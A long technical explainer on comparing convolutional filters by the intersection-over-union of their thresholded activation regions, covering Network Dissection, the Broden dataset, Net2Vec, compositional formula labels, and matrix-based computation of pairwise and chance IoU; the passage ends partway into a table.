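# Comparing convolutional filters by the overlap of their thresholded activation regions

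## Filters, activation maps and the overlap of two regions

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that processes an image through a stack of layers, most of which consist of many small pattern detectors called filters. One way to compare two filters is to run both on the same images, mark the places where each responds strongly, and measure how much the marked places overlap. The usual measure is intersection-over-union (IoU), which is the area that two regions share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Paul Jaccard introduced this measure in 1901 for work on plant diversity. Bădică and Bădică (2026) note in *On the Triangle Inequality for the Jaccard Distance in Arbitrary Lattices* that chemists call it Tanimoto similarity and computer vision researchers call it IoU.

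Interpretability researchers adopted the score through Network Dissection, a 2017 method that uses it to compare a filter's region with a region people have labelled. The score can also compare the regions of two filters. Most of the difficulty lies in the steps before calculating the score, starting with how to define a filter's region.

### From image to activation map

A filter is a small grid of numbers, called weights, that the network learns in training. The layer places this grid over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. It then shifts the grid and repeats the calculation. The sums form the filter's activation map, a grid with one number for each position of the filter.

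*Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) gives an example small enough to follow by hand. The image has 6 rows and 8 columns, all white (value 1) except for four black columns (value 0) in the middle. The filter has two weights, 1 and −1, side by side, so it subtracts each pixel from the one to its left. The resulting activation map has 6 rows and 7 columns, with 1s in the column where white changes to black, −1s in the column where black changes to white, and 0s everywhere else, because the neighbouring pixels there match.

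Most modern networks then apply ReLU, the rectified linear unit, to every number in the map:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(x, 0)$$

ReLU keeps positive values and sets negative values to 0. In the example, this removes the column of −1s and leaves only the white-to-black edge. A second filter with the weights reversed, −1 and 1, marks only the other edge after ReLU. Before ReLU, the two maps are exact negatives of each other, so each can be computed from the other, but afterwards they have no active location in common. Two filters can therefore be very closely related and still have zero overlap. It also matters whether a researcher uses the map from before or after ReLU. Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues (2021), for instance, use the values from before ReLU in *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs*.

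Real filters have more weights than this. A colour image consists of three grids (red, green and blue), and a filter in the first layer has a grid of weights for each. A filter in a deeper layer has a grid of weights for every activation map in the layer before it, and the results are added into a single map. Each filter therefore produces one map, and the layer stacks these maps, as O'Shea (2015) explains in *An Introduction to Convolutional Neural Networks*. This is why papers also call a filter a channel, a unit or (loosely) a neuron, and call its activation map a feature map. Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, describe a layer as having hundreds of filters, each with a map of hundreds of numbers.

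Hundreds is not many for a whole photograph. Maps get coarser with depth because layers can shift the grid by more than one pixel at a time (the step is the stride), and because networks often include pooling, which replaces each small block of the map with its maximum or average. For an input *n* pixels wide, a filter *k* wide, a total of *p* columns of padding around the border and a stride of *s*, the output width is

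$$\left\lfloor \frac{n - k + p + s}{s} \right\rfloor$$

A stride of 2 with suitable padding halves the width. Five halvings reduce an image 224 pixels wide to 112, 56, 28, 14 and finally 7, so a late layer covers the whole picture with 7×7 = 49 cells. AlexNet, an early network that interpretability researchers still study, reduces a width of 227 pixels to 55 with a stride-4 layer, then to 27 and 13 with two poolings, so its later layers have 13×13 = 169 cells. Designers want this loss of detail because the last layer has to determine something about the entire image, such as whether it contains a cat, and coarser maps let each cell draw on a larger area.

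Neighbouring cells in a 7×7 map are 32 pixels apart in the image, but each cell's value depends on a wider patch, called its receptive field. Even two successive layers of 2×2 filters make one output cell depend on nine pixels, and in deep layers the receptive fields of neighbouring cells overlap heavily. Zhang and Zhu add that the part of the receptive field that actually affects the cell's value is smaller than the filter sizes imply. A filter's region drawn on a photograph therefore looks more precise than the activation map it came from.

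### The mask and the score

To get a region out of an activation map, one picks an activation threshold and keeps the cells above it. Write $A_i$ for the value of filter A at cell *i*, and $T_A$ for its threshold. The mask of filter A is the set of cells

$$M_A = \{\, i : A_i > T_A \,\}$$

Filter B gets its own mask from its own threshold, since the values of one filter may run many times higher than those of another. The score is then

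$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|M_A \cap M_B|}{|M_A \cup M_B|} = \frac{|M_A \cap M_B|}{|M_A| + |M_B| - |M_A \cap M_B|}$$

where the bars count cells. Here are two invented 4×4 maps after ReLU, with a threshold of 2.0 for filter A and 0.5 for filter B, and beneath them the two masks on one grid:

```
Filter A                 Filter B
0.0  0.0  0.0  0.0       0.0  0.0  0.1  0.0
0.0  3.1  2.4  0.0       0.0  0.3  0.9  0.7
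0.0  2.8  5.0  0.6       0.0  0.6  1.2  0.8
0.0  0.0  0.9  0.0       0.0  0.0  0.6  0.2

Both masks
.    .    .    .
.    A    AB   B
.    AB   AB   B
.    .    B    .
```

Filter A is active in 4 cells and filter B in 6, and they share 3. The union has 4 + 6 − 3 = 7 cells, so IoU = 3/7 = 0.43.

The score runs from 0, when the masks have no cell in common, to 1, when they are identical. It is symmetric, because swapping the filters changes neither count. A difference in size limits the score: a 4-cell mask and a 6-cell mask can reach at most 4/6 = 0.67, even if the larger contains the smaller, and the score alone does not show that containment. When both masks are empty, the formula gives 0/0. Kosub (2016), in *A note on the triangle inequality for the Jaccard distance*, sets that case to 1 by convention. This works well for sets, but 1 is a strange score for two filters that did not respond.

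Some papers use the Dice score instead, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. For the masks above, it is 6/10 = 0.60. Dice always ranks pairs in the same order as IoU (Dice = 2·IoU / (1 + IoU)), but a Dice of 0.60 and an IoU of 0.60 represent different amounts of overlap.

Neither score measures how strongly a filter responds above the threshold, which may matter. Raising filter A's peak from 5.0 to 50 leaves the IoU at 3/7. *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* (2023), which used Dice to compare maps of human and network attention, lists this as a limitation, since yes/no masks discard everything gradual in the original maps. A graded version of IoU needs no threshold. It takes the smaller and the larger of the two values at each cell, then divides the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger. For the maps above this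 gives 4.2/16.0 = 0.26. Multiplying every value of filter B by four raises the graded score to 0.51, even though B still responds in the same places. The IoU stays at 3/7 as long as B's threshold moves with its values. In a ReLU network such rescaling often doesn't matter, because the next layer can divide the matching weights by four and produce the same output.

### Why 1 − IoU is a distance

Subtracting the score from 1 gives a distance that is 0 for identical masks and grows as they diverge. This distance satisfies the triangle inequality, so for any masks A, B and C, the distance from A to B is at most the distance from A to C plus the distance from C to B. That isn't obvious, because the three distances have different denominators.

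Bădică and Bădică set out a short proof that they adapt from Gilbert (1972). Let *T* be the number of cells in at least one of the three masks. Replacing the denominator by *T* can only raise the distance from A to B when one writes it as 1 − |A∩B|/|A∪B|. It can only lower the other two when one writes them in the form (|A∪C| − |A∩C|)/|A∪C|. It is then enough to show that

$$|A\cup C| + |C\cup B| + |A\cap B| \;\ge\; |A\cap C| + |C\cap B| + T$$

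and one can check this cell by cell. A cell that belongs to A and B but not to C adds 3 to the left side and 1 to the right. A cell in C alone adds 2 to the left and 1 to the right. In each of the five other combinations the two sides gain the same amount.

In terms of the score itself, the result is a guarantee:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) \ge \mathrm{IoU}(A,C) + \mathrm{IoU}(C,B) - 1$$

If two filters each overlap a third at 0.9, they overlap each other at 0.8 or more, but if they each overlap it at only 0.5, they may not overlap each other at all. For example, if filter C covers a whole dog, filter A its front half and filter B its back half, then A and B each score 0.5 with C and 0 with each other. Groups built by chaining moderate overlaps together can therefore contain filters that never respond in the same place.

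### Two comparisons with one formula

Neither mask in the formula has to come from a filter. *CHEM* (2025) applies the formula to pairs of maps that flag where an image-processing network may have invented detail. In interpretability research, one of the two masks usually comes from human annotators. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compares each filter's mask with regions that annotators outlined and named, and treats the IoU as the filter's accuracy in detecting the named thing. *Net2Vec* (2018) does the same with 682 labelled concepts, and *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Latent Visual-Semantic Filter Attention* (2022) also scores filter masks against annotation masks.

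When both masks come from filters, neither is the ground truth. A high IoU then means that the two filters respond in the same places on the images used, but it doesn't identify what is in those places. This limitation matters more in deep layers, where, as Zhang and Zhu point out, a single filter usually responds to a mixture of patterns, such as both the head and the tail of an animal. Another filter might respond to the head but to none of the first filter's other patterns.

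Published work appears to compare filters with labels far more often than with each other. There is no settled procedure for comparing two filters, so a researcher who tries it will probably borrow the one used with labels, which sets a separate threshold for each filter so that only a small top fraction of its values passes, and computes a single score over the whole image collection. Label-based methods already commonly borrow from one another in this way. *Net2Vec* kept Network Dissection's threshold rule specifically to match the earlier work. Varshneya and colleagues compare filters with each other but follow the convention only in part. They replace the yes/no mask with a smooth one whose distance reduces to 1 − IoU when the values are all 0 or 1, and return to Network Dissection's threshold when they score their filters against labels. Some caution about the borrowed settings seems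 sensible, since Bau and colleagues devised them for comparing a filter with a fixed, finely drawn annotation. When two filters are compared, both activation maps are coarse and both masks change with their thresholds.

Comparing filters can reveal near-duplicates in a layer, which helps anyone who wants to shrink the network or avoid explaining the same filter twice. It can also sort a layer's hundreds of filters into groups, which makes them easier to survey. This grouping doesn't have to involve masks. For example, *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) groups filters by cosine similarity, computed directly on the activation values. Comparison also helps match filters across networks. If two networks start training from different random weights, filter 12 in one has no particular relation to filter 12 in the other. Finding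 its counterpart, if it has one, means showing both networks the same images and comparing where their filters respond.

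## How Network Dissection scores a filter against a labelled concept

### Naming filters before 2017

Before Network Dissection, researchers usually worked out what a filter responds to by looking at the images that activate it most. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, pointed out that if a filter's ten strongest images all show cats, this doesn't show how it responds to other pictures of cats. They asked whether any filter behaves like a "grandmother cell", neuroscientists' term for a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to something very specific, such as one's grandmother's face. A grandmother cell for cats would respond strongly to all cats and to nothing else.

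They ran this test on the 256 filters in AlexNet's fifth and last convolutional layer (conv5), using labelled objects from 20 classes. For each object, they took a filter's highest response in its activation map and checked how well that one number separated the class from the other 19. They found filters resembling grandmother cells for only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats. They also counted how many filters a simple classifier needs to reach 90% of the performance it gets from all 256. It needed 15 for people, 100 for sofas and around 30 to 40 for most classes.

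Keeping only the highest response in each map discards its location. In another of their experiments, on object detection, conv5 scored 47.6 out of 100 with its maps intact and 25.4 with each map reduced to its maximum. When they kept the locations but replaced every positive value with 1, the score was 45.7, so a binary map seems to keep most of the information needed for this task. However, they set the threshold at zero, which leaves about 28% of conv5 values active, far more than the thresholds in later work do.

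Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, trained networks to recognise scenes and found filters in them that detected objects, although the training never included the notion of an object. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, describe how people named those filters. Three raters independently looked at the image patches that activated a filter most, wrote a short phrase and gave a confidence score. This takes a lot of labour for a large network and doesn't measure where the filter responds.

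Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari came closer to an overlap score in 2016. According to *Net2Vec*, they measured how much a filter's most activating patches overlapped with labelled boxes, also collected human judgements, and concluded that only a few filters encode a concept robustly.

### The Broden images

Bau and colleagues wanted a score that needed no human to look at each filter, so they moved the human work into the images. They merged five existing labelled collections into one, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, or Broden. It has over 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts in six categories:

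| Category | Labels | Average images per label |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

The category counts add up to 1,376 rather than 1,197, presumably because some words belong to more than one category. Objects, parts and materials are labelled pixel by pixel, while scene and texture labels cover the whole image. An automatic procedure gave every pixel one of eleven colour names.

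To build Broden, Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, ignored position words such as "left", and dropped labels with fewer than 10 images. One pixel can carry several labels. For example, a pixel labelled "left front cat leg" in one of the original collections counts as "cat", as "leg" and, if the cat is black, as "black". A label's score may rest on anything from a few dozen images for a scene to tens of thousands for a colour.

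Broden serves as the probe set, meaning the images on which one runs the filters.

### From activation map to label

The procedure first fixes an activation threshold for each filter. For filter *k*, it collects the values $a_k$ from every cell of the activation map on every image and chooses $T_k$ so that

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

Only the top 0.5% of a filter's values pass the threshold. A layer with 13×13 maps produces about 10 million values per filter on 60,000 images, of which about 50,000 pass. These can be spread unevenly, with many in one image and none in another. Zhou and colleagues chose such a tight threshold to bring out specific concepts, because looser thresholds tended to match filters with colours and textures.

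The activation map is much coarser than Broden's outlines, so bilinear interpolation enlarges it to their resolution. Each new point is an average of the four nearest cells, weighted towards the closer ones. Bau and colleagues place each cell's value at the centre of its receptive field before interpolating, which keeps the enlarged map roughly aligned with the picture. Thresholding the enlarged map at $T_k$ then gives the mask $M_k(x)$ for image *x*.

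Write $L_c(x)$ for the region of image *x* that carries label *c*. The score is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

This is pooled IoU, the total shared area over all images divided by the total area of the unions. The sums skip images that have no label in the same category as *c*. For example, a close-up of woven fabric from the texture collection has no object labels, so it doesn't count toward the score for "dog". If it did, any response there would count as a false alarm, even a response to an unlabelled dog.

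A filter counts as a detector for a concept if its pooled IoU exceeds 0.04. Bau and colleagues do not derive this cut-off, but they report that changing it alters how many detectors each network has while leaving the ordering of the networks stable. A mask limited to the strongest half per cent of responses can't cover much of a large object, so even a useful detector can have a low IoU. At the upper end, Zhou and colleagues found bus and airplane detectors with scores above 0.25.

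Many filters pass the cut-off for more than one concept, and the procedure keeps only the highest-scoring label for each. It then summarises a layer by counting the different labels its filters received, so five airplane filters add one to the count. Bau and colleagues call this count the number of unique detectors.

However, five filters with the same label may respond in different places. One might respond to wings and another to tails, and at scores around 0.25 the triangle inequality does not guarantee that they overlap. Shared labels can suggest which filters to compare directly, but they can't replace that comparison.

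A filter can also fail to get a label even if it is selective. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a filter for the corner of a room, which has no label in Broden. A filter for the legs of wooden stools would score poorly on "chair" because it is too specific. The method also misses concepts that several filters represent jointly.

### Checking the labels against people

To see whether the labels made sense, Bau and colleagues asked raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge labels for filters in an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. Each rater saw 15 images with a filter's most strongly activating regions highlighted, along with a word or phrase as the label, and voted on whether the label described most of those regions. Some labels came from Network Dissection and others from the people who had named the filters for the 2014 study. The raters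 did not know where each label came from.

The comparison covers only filters for which raters had accepted the human description as valid:

| Layer | Filters included | Human labels judged descriptive | Network Dissection labels judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
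| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The gap between raters' acceptance of human and automatic labels narrows from 45 percentage points in conv1 to 20 in conv5. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result for automatic labels in conv1 to Broden's vocabulary, whose colours and textures describe only a minority of the patterns in that layer. The breakdown by Zhou and colleagues suggests that textures remain a problem in deeper layers. In conv5, raters accepted 75% of the automatic labels for object filters but only 39% for texture filters. They accepted 96% of the human labels for the same texture filters.

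Some disagreements between human descriptions and automatic labels are hard to call errors. People described one conv4 filter as "horizontal lines" where the automatic label was "crosswalk", and another filter as "windows" where the label was "chequered". In each case, both names may fit the highlighted patches, but they would lead to different predictions about new images.

The 71% probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. It leaves out the 62 conv5 filters that people could not describe convincingly. The raters also judged only a filter's strongest responses, while the IoU covers the whole probe set, so the human check has the same gap that Agrawal and colleagues had identified.

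### Rotating the filters

Szegedy and colleagues had argued in 2013 that random mixtures of filters are just as interpretable as single filters, which raised a deeper doubt about whether individual filters are meaningful at all. If they were right, labelling a single filter would reveal little about how the network organises information, since almost any weighted sum of filters could be labelled too.

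Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 filters of conv5 in the same scene-trained AlexNet. They drew a random rotation *Q*, a 256×256 matrix that preserves lengths and angles, and used it to replace the 256 activation maps with 256 new ones, each a weighted sum of all the originals. The rotation loses no information. If *f* is the network up to conv5 and *g* is the rest, then

$$g(f(x)) = g(Q^{T} Q f(x))$$

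so a network that undoes the rotation before its next layer gives exactly the same answers as the original. They then ran the whole scoring procedure on the new maps.

The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. The number fell gradually as the rotation increased. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number dropped in both. To check that a network can learn from rotated maps, they also retrained the layers above conv5. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original maps and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

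These results don't quite show that Szegedy and colleagues misread their images. According to *Net2Vec*, their evidence was that the patches that most activate a random mixture also look coherent. Zhou and colleagues sometimes saw the same thing. The top patches for one random mixture looked like a very consistent set of heads, yet the mixture's IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the best single filter's. So part of the disagreement seems to come from looking only at the top images.

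The 80% drop under rotation is also a reason to treat single filters as sensible units of comparison, at least in this layer of AlexNet and for concepts labelled in Broden. If random mixtures of filters had matched concepts as well as single filters do, pairing a filter in one network with a filter in another would mean pairing two arbitrary directions.

### Comparing whole networks by their labels

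Most of the original study compared networks by their number of unique detectors. In AlexNet, colour and texture detectors dominated the first two layers, and more object and part detectors appeared in conv5. ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Training on scenes produced more unique detectors than training on objects. Networks trained without human labels, for example by colouring in grey photographs, developed many texture detectors but few object detectors. Three AlexNets trained from different random weights had similar counts.

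The number of unique detectors rises with the number of filters, which Zhou and colleagues list as a bias in favour of large networks. Tripling conv5 from 256 to 768 filters produced many more unique detectors, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 did not add significantly more. Equal counts are also weak evidence that two networks contain the same filters.

One experiment did follow individual filters. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained to classify objects, continued its training on scenes, and compared each conv5 filter's label before and after. The label stayed the same for 139 of the 256 filters. Among the 117 that changed, one went from white dogs to waterfalls. Going by labels alone, this is a complete change, but the researchers judged that 47 of the 117 still responded to a similar shape, 31 to a similar texture and 18 to similar colours. Measuring the overlap between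 the old and new masks directly might have captured some of that similarity.

### Net2Vec and combinations of filters

*Net2Vec* (2018) kept the 0.5% threshold but changed much of the rest of the method. It applies the threshold before enlarging the resulting mask. The order affects the size of small regions. Suppose a single cell is above the threshold and all its neighbours are at zero. Enlarging first produces a region of about 0.61 of a cell's area when the peak is twice the threshold, but only 0.09 when the peak is 1.25 times the threshold. Thresholding first produces a region of the same size in both cases.

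Network Dissection looks for the best concept for each filter, whereas *Net2Vec* looks for the best filter for each concept. It chooses that filter using training images and reports the filter's score on separate validation images. This is an improvement because the highest of several hundred scores is likely to be partly due to chance, and scoring the chosen filter on new images removes that effect.

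*Net2Vec* also computes the score for a concept only on images that contain it, while Network Dissection includes every image with a label of the same category. For example, one AlexNet filter in *Net2Vec* responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. When *Net2Vec* scores this filter on "cow", it ignores the filter's responses in pictures that contain horses but no cows. Network Dissection would include those responses in the union, which would lower the score. The two studies' scores are therefore not directly comparable, even though both are pooled IoU with the same activation threshold.

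The main experiment asked whether several filters together match a concept better than the best single one. For each concept, *Net2Vec* learns a weight $w_k$ for every filter in the layer and predicts that the concept is present wherever

$$\sum_k w_k\,[A_k > T_k] > 0$$

The bracket is 1 where filter *k* is active and 0 elsewhere, so each active filter adds its weight to the sum. On validation images, the combination matched or beat the best single filter for 91.6% of concepts in conv1 and 75.7% in conv5. For some colours it scored up to four times higher. The concepts on which it scored lower were mostly those with few training images, or objects that covered less than 1% of the picture on average. Performance in conv5 peaked at about 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

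This fits the earlier finding by Agrawal and colleagues, from a cruder test, that a few concepts have a nearly dedicated filter but most are spread over several. It is also consistent with the rotation experiment, because a single filter can match a concept much better than a random mixture of filters does and still match it less well than a mixture fitted to that concept. A filter without a good match in another network may therefore still correspond to a group of filters there.

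*Net2Vec* also reports per-image IoU, which divides the shared area by the union separately in each picture. Here is an invented example with three images that all contain the concept:

| Image | Mask | Label | Shared | Union | Per-image IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 120 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0 |

The pooled IoU is 80/500 = 0.16, the average per-image IoU is 0.22, and one image in three has an IoU above 0.04. Bau and colleagues set their cut-off of 0.04 for the pooled score. Applied to a single image, the cut-off instead tests whether the filter overlaps a little with the concept in that image.

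Zeros like those in the example are common. For many images of a concept, the best single filter had a per-image IoU of exactly 0, often because none of its values passed the threshold. A filter can therefore get a respectable pooled score even if it responds well to some dogs and not at all to many others.

### Replacing human labels with a segmentation model

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, revised the method in two main ways. They raised the share of values that pass the threshold from 0.5% to 1%, and they replaced human outlines with the output of a segmentation model, a separate network that labels each pixel. The probe set could then include any photograph, and even pictures no person had ever seen, so they could study a network that generates images as well as one that classifies them.

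Researchers scored each filter of a VGG-16 scene classifier against 1,825 concepts, using images not used in its training, and kept the IoU cut-off for a match at 0.04. The 512 filters of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One filter had an IoU of 0.09 with "airplane". Its peak response alone could distinguish airplanes from other objects in a different image collection with 85.6% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. The researchers also switched filters off to see which scenes the network then failed to recognise.

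The segmentation model's average IoU against human labels was 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. A filter may therefore score low because the reference mask is wrong, or high because it makes the same mistake as the segmentation model. The activation threshold also changed between 2017 and 2020, so a score of 0.05 is not quite equivalent across the two years, despite the shared cut-off.

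### From single labels to logical formulas

A single word can be a poor description of a filter that responds to several things. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the 0.5% threshold and the IoU but scored each filter against logical formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". There are too many formulas to try them all, so they used a beam search. It starts with single concepts and keeps the ten best. It then extends each with another concept using AND, OR or NOT, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the formulas reach a set length.

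"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" labels each filter with a logical formula that can combine several concepts. For the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained ResNet-18, the average IoU was 0.059 with one concept per filter, as in Network Dissection, and 0.099 with up to ten. One filter, labelled "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05, responded to sports fields in general. A formula that joined pitches, courts and stadiums and excluded football fields raised its IoU to 0.17.

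Some increase in IoU was close to inevitable, because a search that allows up to ten concepts can also return a formula with one. A higher IoU doesn't guarantee that a formula describes a single idea. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 filters by hand and judged that 88 (69%) had learned some meaningful combination, while the other 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. Of those 88 filters, 28 responded to a recognisable visual pattern for which Broden had no label. For example, the filter with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" in effect detects vertical rails.

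An average of 0.099 still leaves about 90% of the combined area unshared. Mu and Andreas suggest that noisy activations, filter errors and missing concepts may explain this. Two filters can be compared directly without these formulas, so a filter for vertical rails would match another such filter even if the pattern has no name.

### Letting the user choose the concepts

*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, November 2025) removes the fixed list of concepts. The user types in any words, and an open-vocabulary segmentation model, which can look for things described in text, marks them in the images. The method then searches for formulas of up to three concepts, much as before.

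They also stopped using only the highest activations. Following earlier work, they use a clustering algorithm to divide a filter's activations into five ranges and find a formula for each. On a scene-trained ResNet-18, average IoU was about 0.21 for the weakest range and between 0.065 and 0.079 for the strongest, depending on the source of the masks. The weakest range scored highest even though its explanations were often uninformative. When nothing matched, the search returned a common concept such as "building" or "person". A high IoU can evidently come from two large regions that are mostly unrelated.

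In the strongest range, model-made masks gave an average score of 0.079 and human-made masks 0.070. Each method appears to be scored against its own masks, so the higher score doesn't show that the model's outlines are more accurate. The two sources of masks led to the same concepts 86% of the time in the weakest range but only 56% in the strongest, which is the range closest to what Network Dissection examines. Some differences were trivial, such as "CD player" against "video player". In other cases, neither list of concepts had a word for the pattern the filter seemed to pick up.

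La Rosa and Gilpin tested a network that classifies bird species, and their results show how much the explanations depend on the probe set. The bird photographs had no suitable human outlines, so for comparison the researchers ran the network on general scenes that people had already labelled. Some of the bird classifier's filters then matched "pool table" with an IoU of 0.328 and "car" with 0.22, higher than most scores in the Network Dissection literature. When 100 participants rated the explanations for relevance from 1 to 5, those based on the general scenes averaged 1.51, while those based on the bird photographs, with concepts chosen for the task, averaged 4.30.

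## Computing the overlap between two filters

To compare two filters, a researcher can keep most of Network Dissection's procedure but replace the human-labeled mask with a second filter's mask. Because this requires no labels, any collection of images can serve as the probe set. The calculation is short enough that one computer can do it for a whole layer at once. The result is harder to interpret, because an IoU of 0.10 can be far above chance for one pair of filters and below chance for another.

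### From images to a score

Both filters have to run on the same probe set, with the images prepared in the same way. This is automatic for two filters in one network. Two networks often come with different rules for resizing and cropping, and if a researcher applies each network's own rules, the top-left cells of the two activation maps cover different parts of the image. The researcher should also take both maps before ReLU or both after it.

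Each filter then needs its own activation threshold. Network Dissection, for example, sets it so that the top 0.5% of the filter's values exceed it. Because the threshold depends on the filter's values across all images, the program can't form any masks until it has processed every image. A layer of 512 filters with 14×14 maps produces about 6 billion values on 60,000 images, or 24 gigabytes at four bytes each. One way to avoid storing them all is to run the images twice. In the first run, the program keeps a small running summary of each filter's values and estimates the threshold from it. In the second, it compares each value with the threshold and stores only whether the value exceeds it. At one bit per cell, the masks for the whole layer take up about 0.75 gigabytes.

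The two masks also need a common grid. Filters in the same layer already share one, so a researcher can compare them cell by cell and skip Network Dissection's enlargement step and its errors. For a 7×7 map and a 14×14 map, the simplest solution is to copy each cell of the coarser mask into a 2×2 block. Sizes such as 7×7 and 13×13 don't divide evenly, so they require interpolation. Enlarging both masks further by copying cells multiplies the intersection and the union by the same number, so their ratio doesn't change.

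What remains is to count the intersection and the union on each image and compute the pooled IoU from the two totals.

### Every pair in a layer at once

A layer of 512 filters contains 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs. A single matrix product gives the intersections for all of them, so they don't have to be compared one by one. *Communication-Efficient Jaccard Similarity for High-Performance Distributed Genome Comparisons* (Besta, Kanakagiri and colleagues, 2019) uses this method to compare DNA samples, treating each as a set of short sequences. The method applies directly to filters.

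Build a matrix *A* with one row for every cell of every image and one column for every filter. An entry is 1 if the filter is active at that cell and 0 otherwise. Here is an invented case with six cells and three filters:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&0\\ 1&1&0\\ 1&0&0\\ 0&1&1\\ 0&0&1\\ 0&0&0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad B = A^{T}A = \begin{pmatrix} 3&2&0\\ 2&3&1\\ 0&1&2 \end{pmatrix}$$

To get the entry of *B* for filters 1 and 2, one multiplies their columns row by row and adds the results. Only a row with a 1 in both columns contributes, so the sum is the number of shared cells, here 2. On the diagonal, each filter meets itself and the sum is the size of its mask. The unions follow from the sizes:

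$$\mathrm{IoU}_{ij} = \frac{B_{ij}}{B_{ii} + B_{jj} - B_{ij}}$$

Filters 1 and 2 score 2/(3 + 3 − 2) = 0.50, filters 2 and 3 score 1/(3 + 2 − 1) = 0.25, and filters 1 and 3 score 0. In Python with the NumPy library, the whole calculation takes four lines:

```
A = masks.reshape(-1, 512).astype("float32")   # masks: images x rows x columns x filters
B = A.T @ A                                    # shared cells for every pair
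size = B.diagonal()                            # cells in each mask
iou = B / (size[:, None] + size[None, :] - B)
```

The first line converts the masks to decimal numbers so that NumPy counts the cells each pair shares. If the masks stayed in yes/no form, NumPy would return only whether each pair shares any cell.

The matrix *A* may be too large for memory, but *B* has only 512 rows and columns. Besta and colleagues read *A* in batches of rows, drop rows that contain only zeros, add each batch's product to a running total, and divide only at the end. Their genome comparison covered 446,506 samples and ran on up to 1,024 linked computers, so comparing a layer of filters is a small computation next to theirs. To compare two networks, one multiplies the transposed matrix of the first by the matrix of the second. With 512 filters in each, this gives 262,144 pairs.

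### Pooled and per-image IoU

The matrix product gives pooled IoU, which can differ a lot from the average of the scores on single images. Suppose two filters produce these masks on three images:

| Image | Mask A | Mask B | Shared | Union | Per-image IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 42 | 30 | 55 | |

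The pooled IoU is 30/55 = 0.55, while the mean of the three per-image scores is 0.20. Both calculations are correct. Pooled IoU is also an average of the per-image scores, but one that weights each image by the size of its union. Writing $U_x$ for the union on image *x*,

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_x \frac{U_x}{\sum_y U_y}\,\mathrm{IoU}_x$$

In the example, image 1 has 50/55 of the weight.

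Pooled IoU is the fraction of cells where both filters are active, out of all cells where at least one is. The per-image mean measures how well the two regions match in an average image. Pooled IoU is usually more useful for finding near-duplicate filters, because the per-image mean gives a single stray cell in image 3 as much influence as two 40-cell masks. However, a few images can determine the pooled score. Without image 1, it drops from 0.55 to 0.

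Some papers use more than one version of IoU. *Echofilter* (2022), which describes a network for cleaning up underwater sonar recordings, reports pooled IoU for two data sets and the mean IoU over files for a third. For all three, it estimates the uncertainty of the score from how much IoU varies between files. The variation between images can be used in the same way when comparing filters. If per-image scores vary widely, the pooled score probably depends on which images are in the probe set.

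A third option is to compute the share of images on which the IoU reaches some cut-off. *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (2020) defines both this share and the per-image mean for comparing filters with labelled objects. In the example, one image in three reaches a cut-off of 0.5. Both per-image versions need a rule for images on which neither filter is active, which are common when thresholds are tight. Pooled IoU avoids this problem because such images add nothing to either total.

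### What unrelated filters would score

Two masks usually overlap a little even if the filters have nothing to do with each other. Suppose mask A covers a fraction *p* of all cells, mask B covers a fraction *q*, and the location of one reveals nothing about the location of the other. Then A covers the same fraction *p* of B's cells as of any other cells, so the two share a fraction *pq* of the total and together cover *p* + *q* − *pq*. Dividing gives the chance IoU:

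$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{chance}} = \frac{pq}{p + q - pq}$$

For masks of equal size, it simplifies to *p*/(2 − *p*).

| Share of cells in each mask | Chance IoU |
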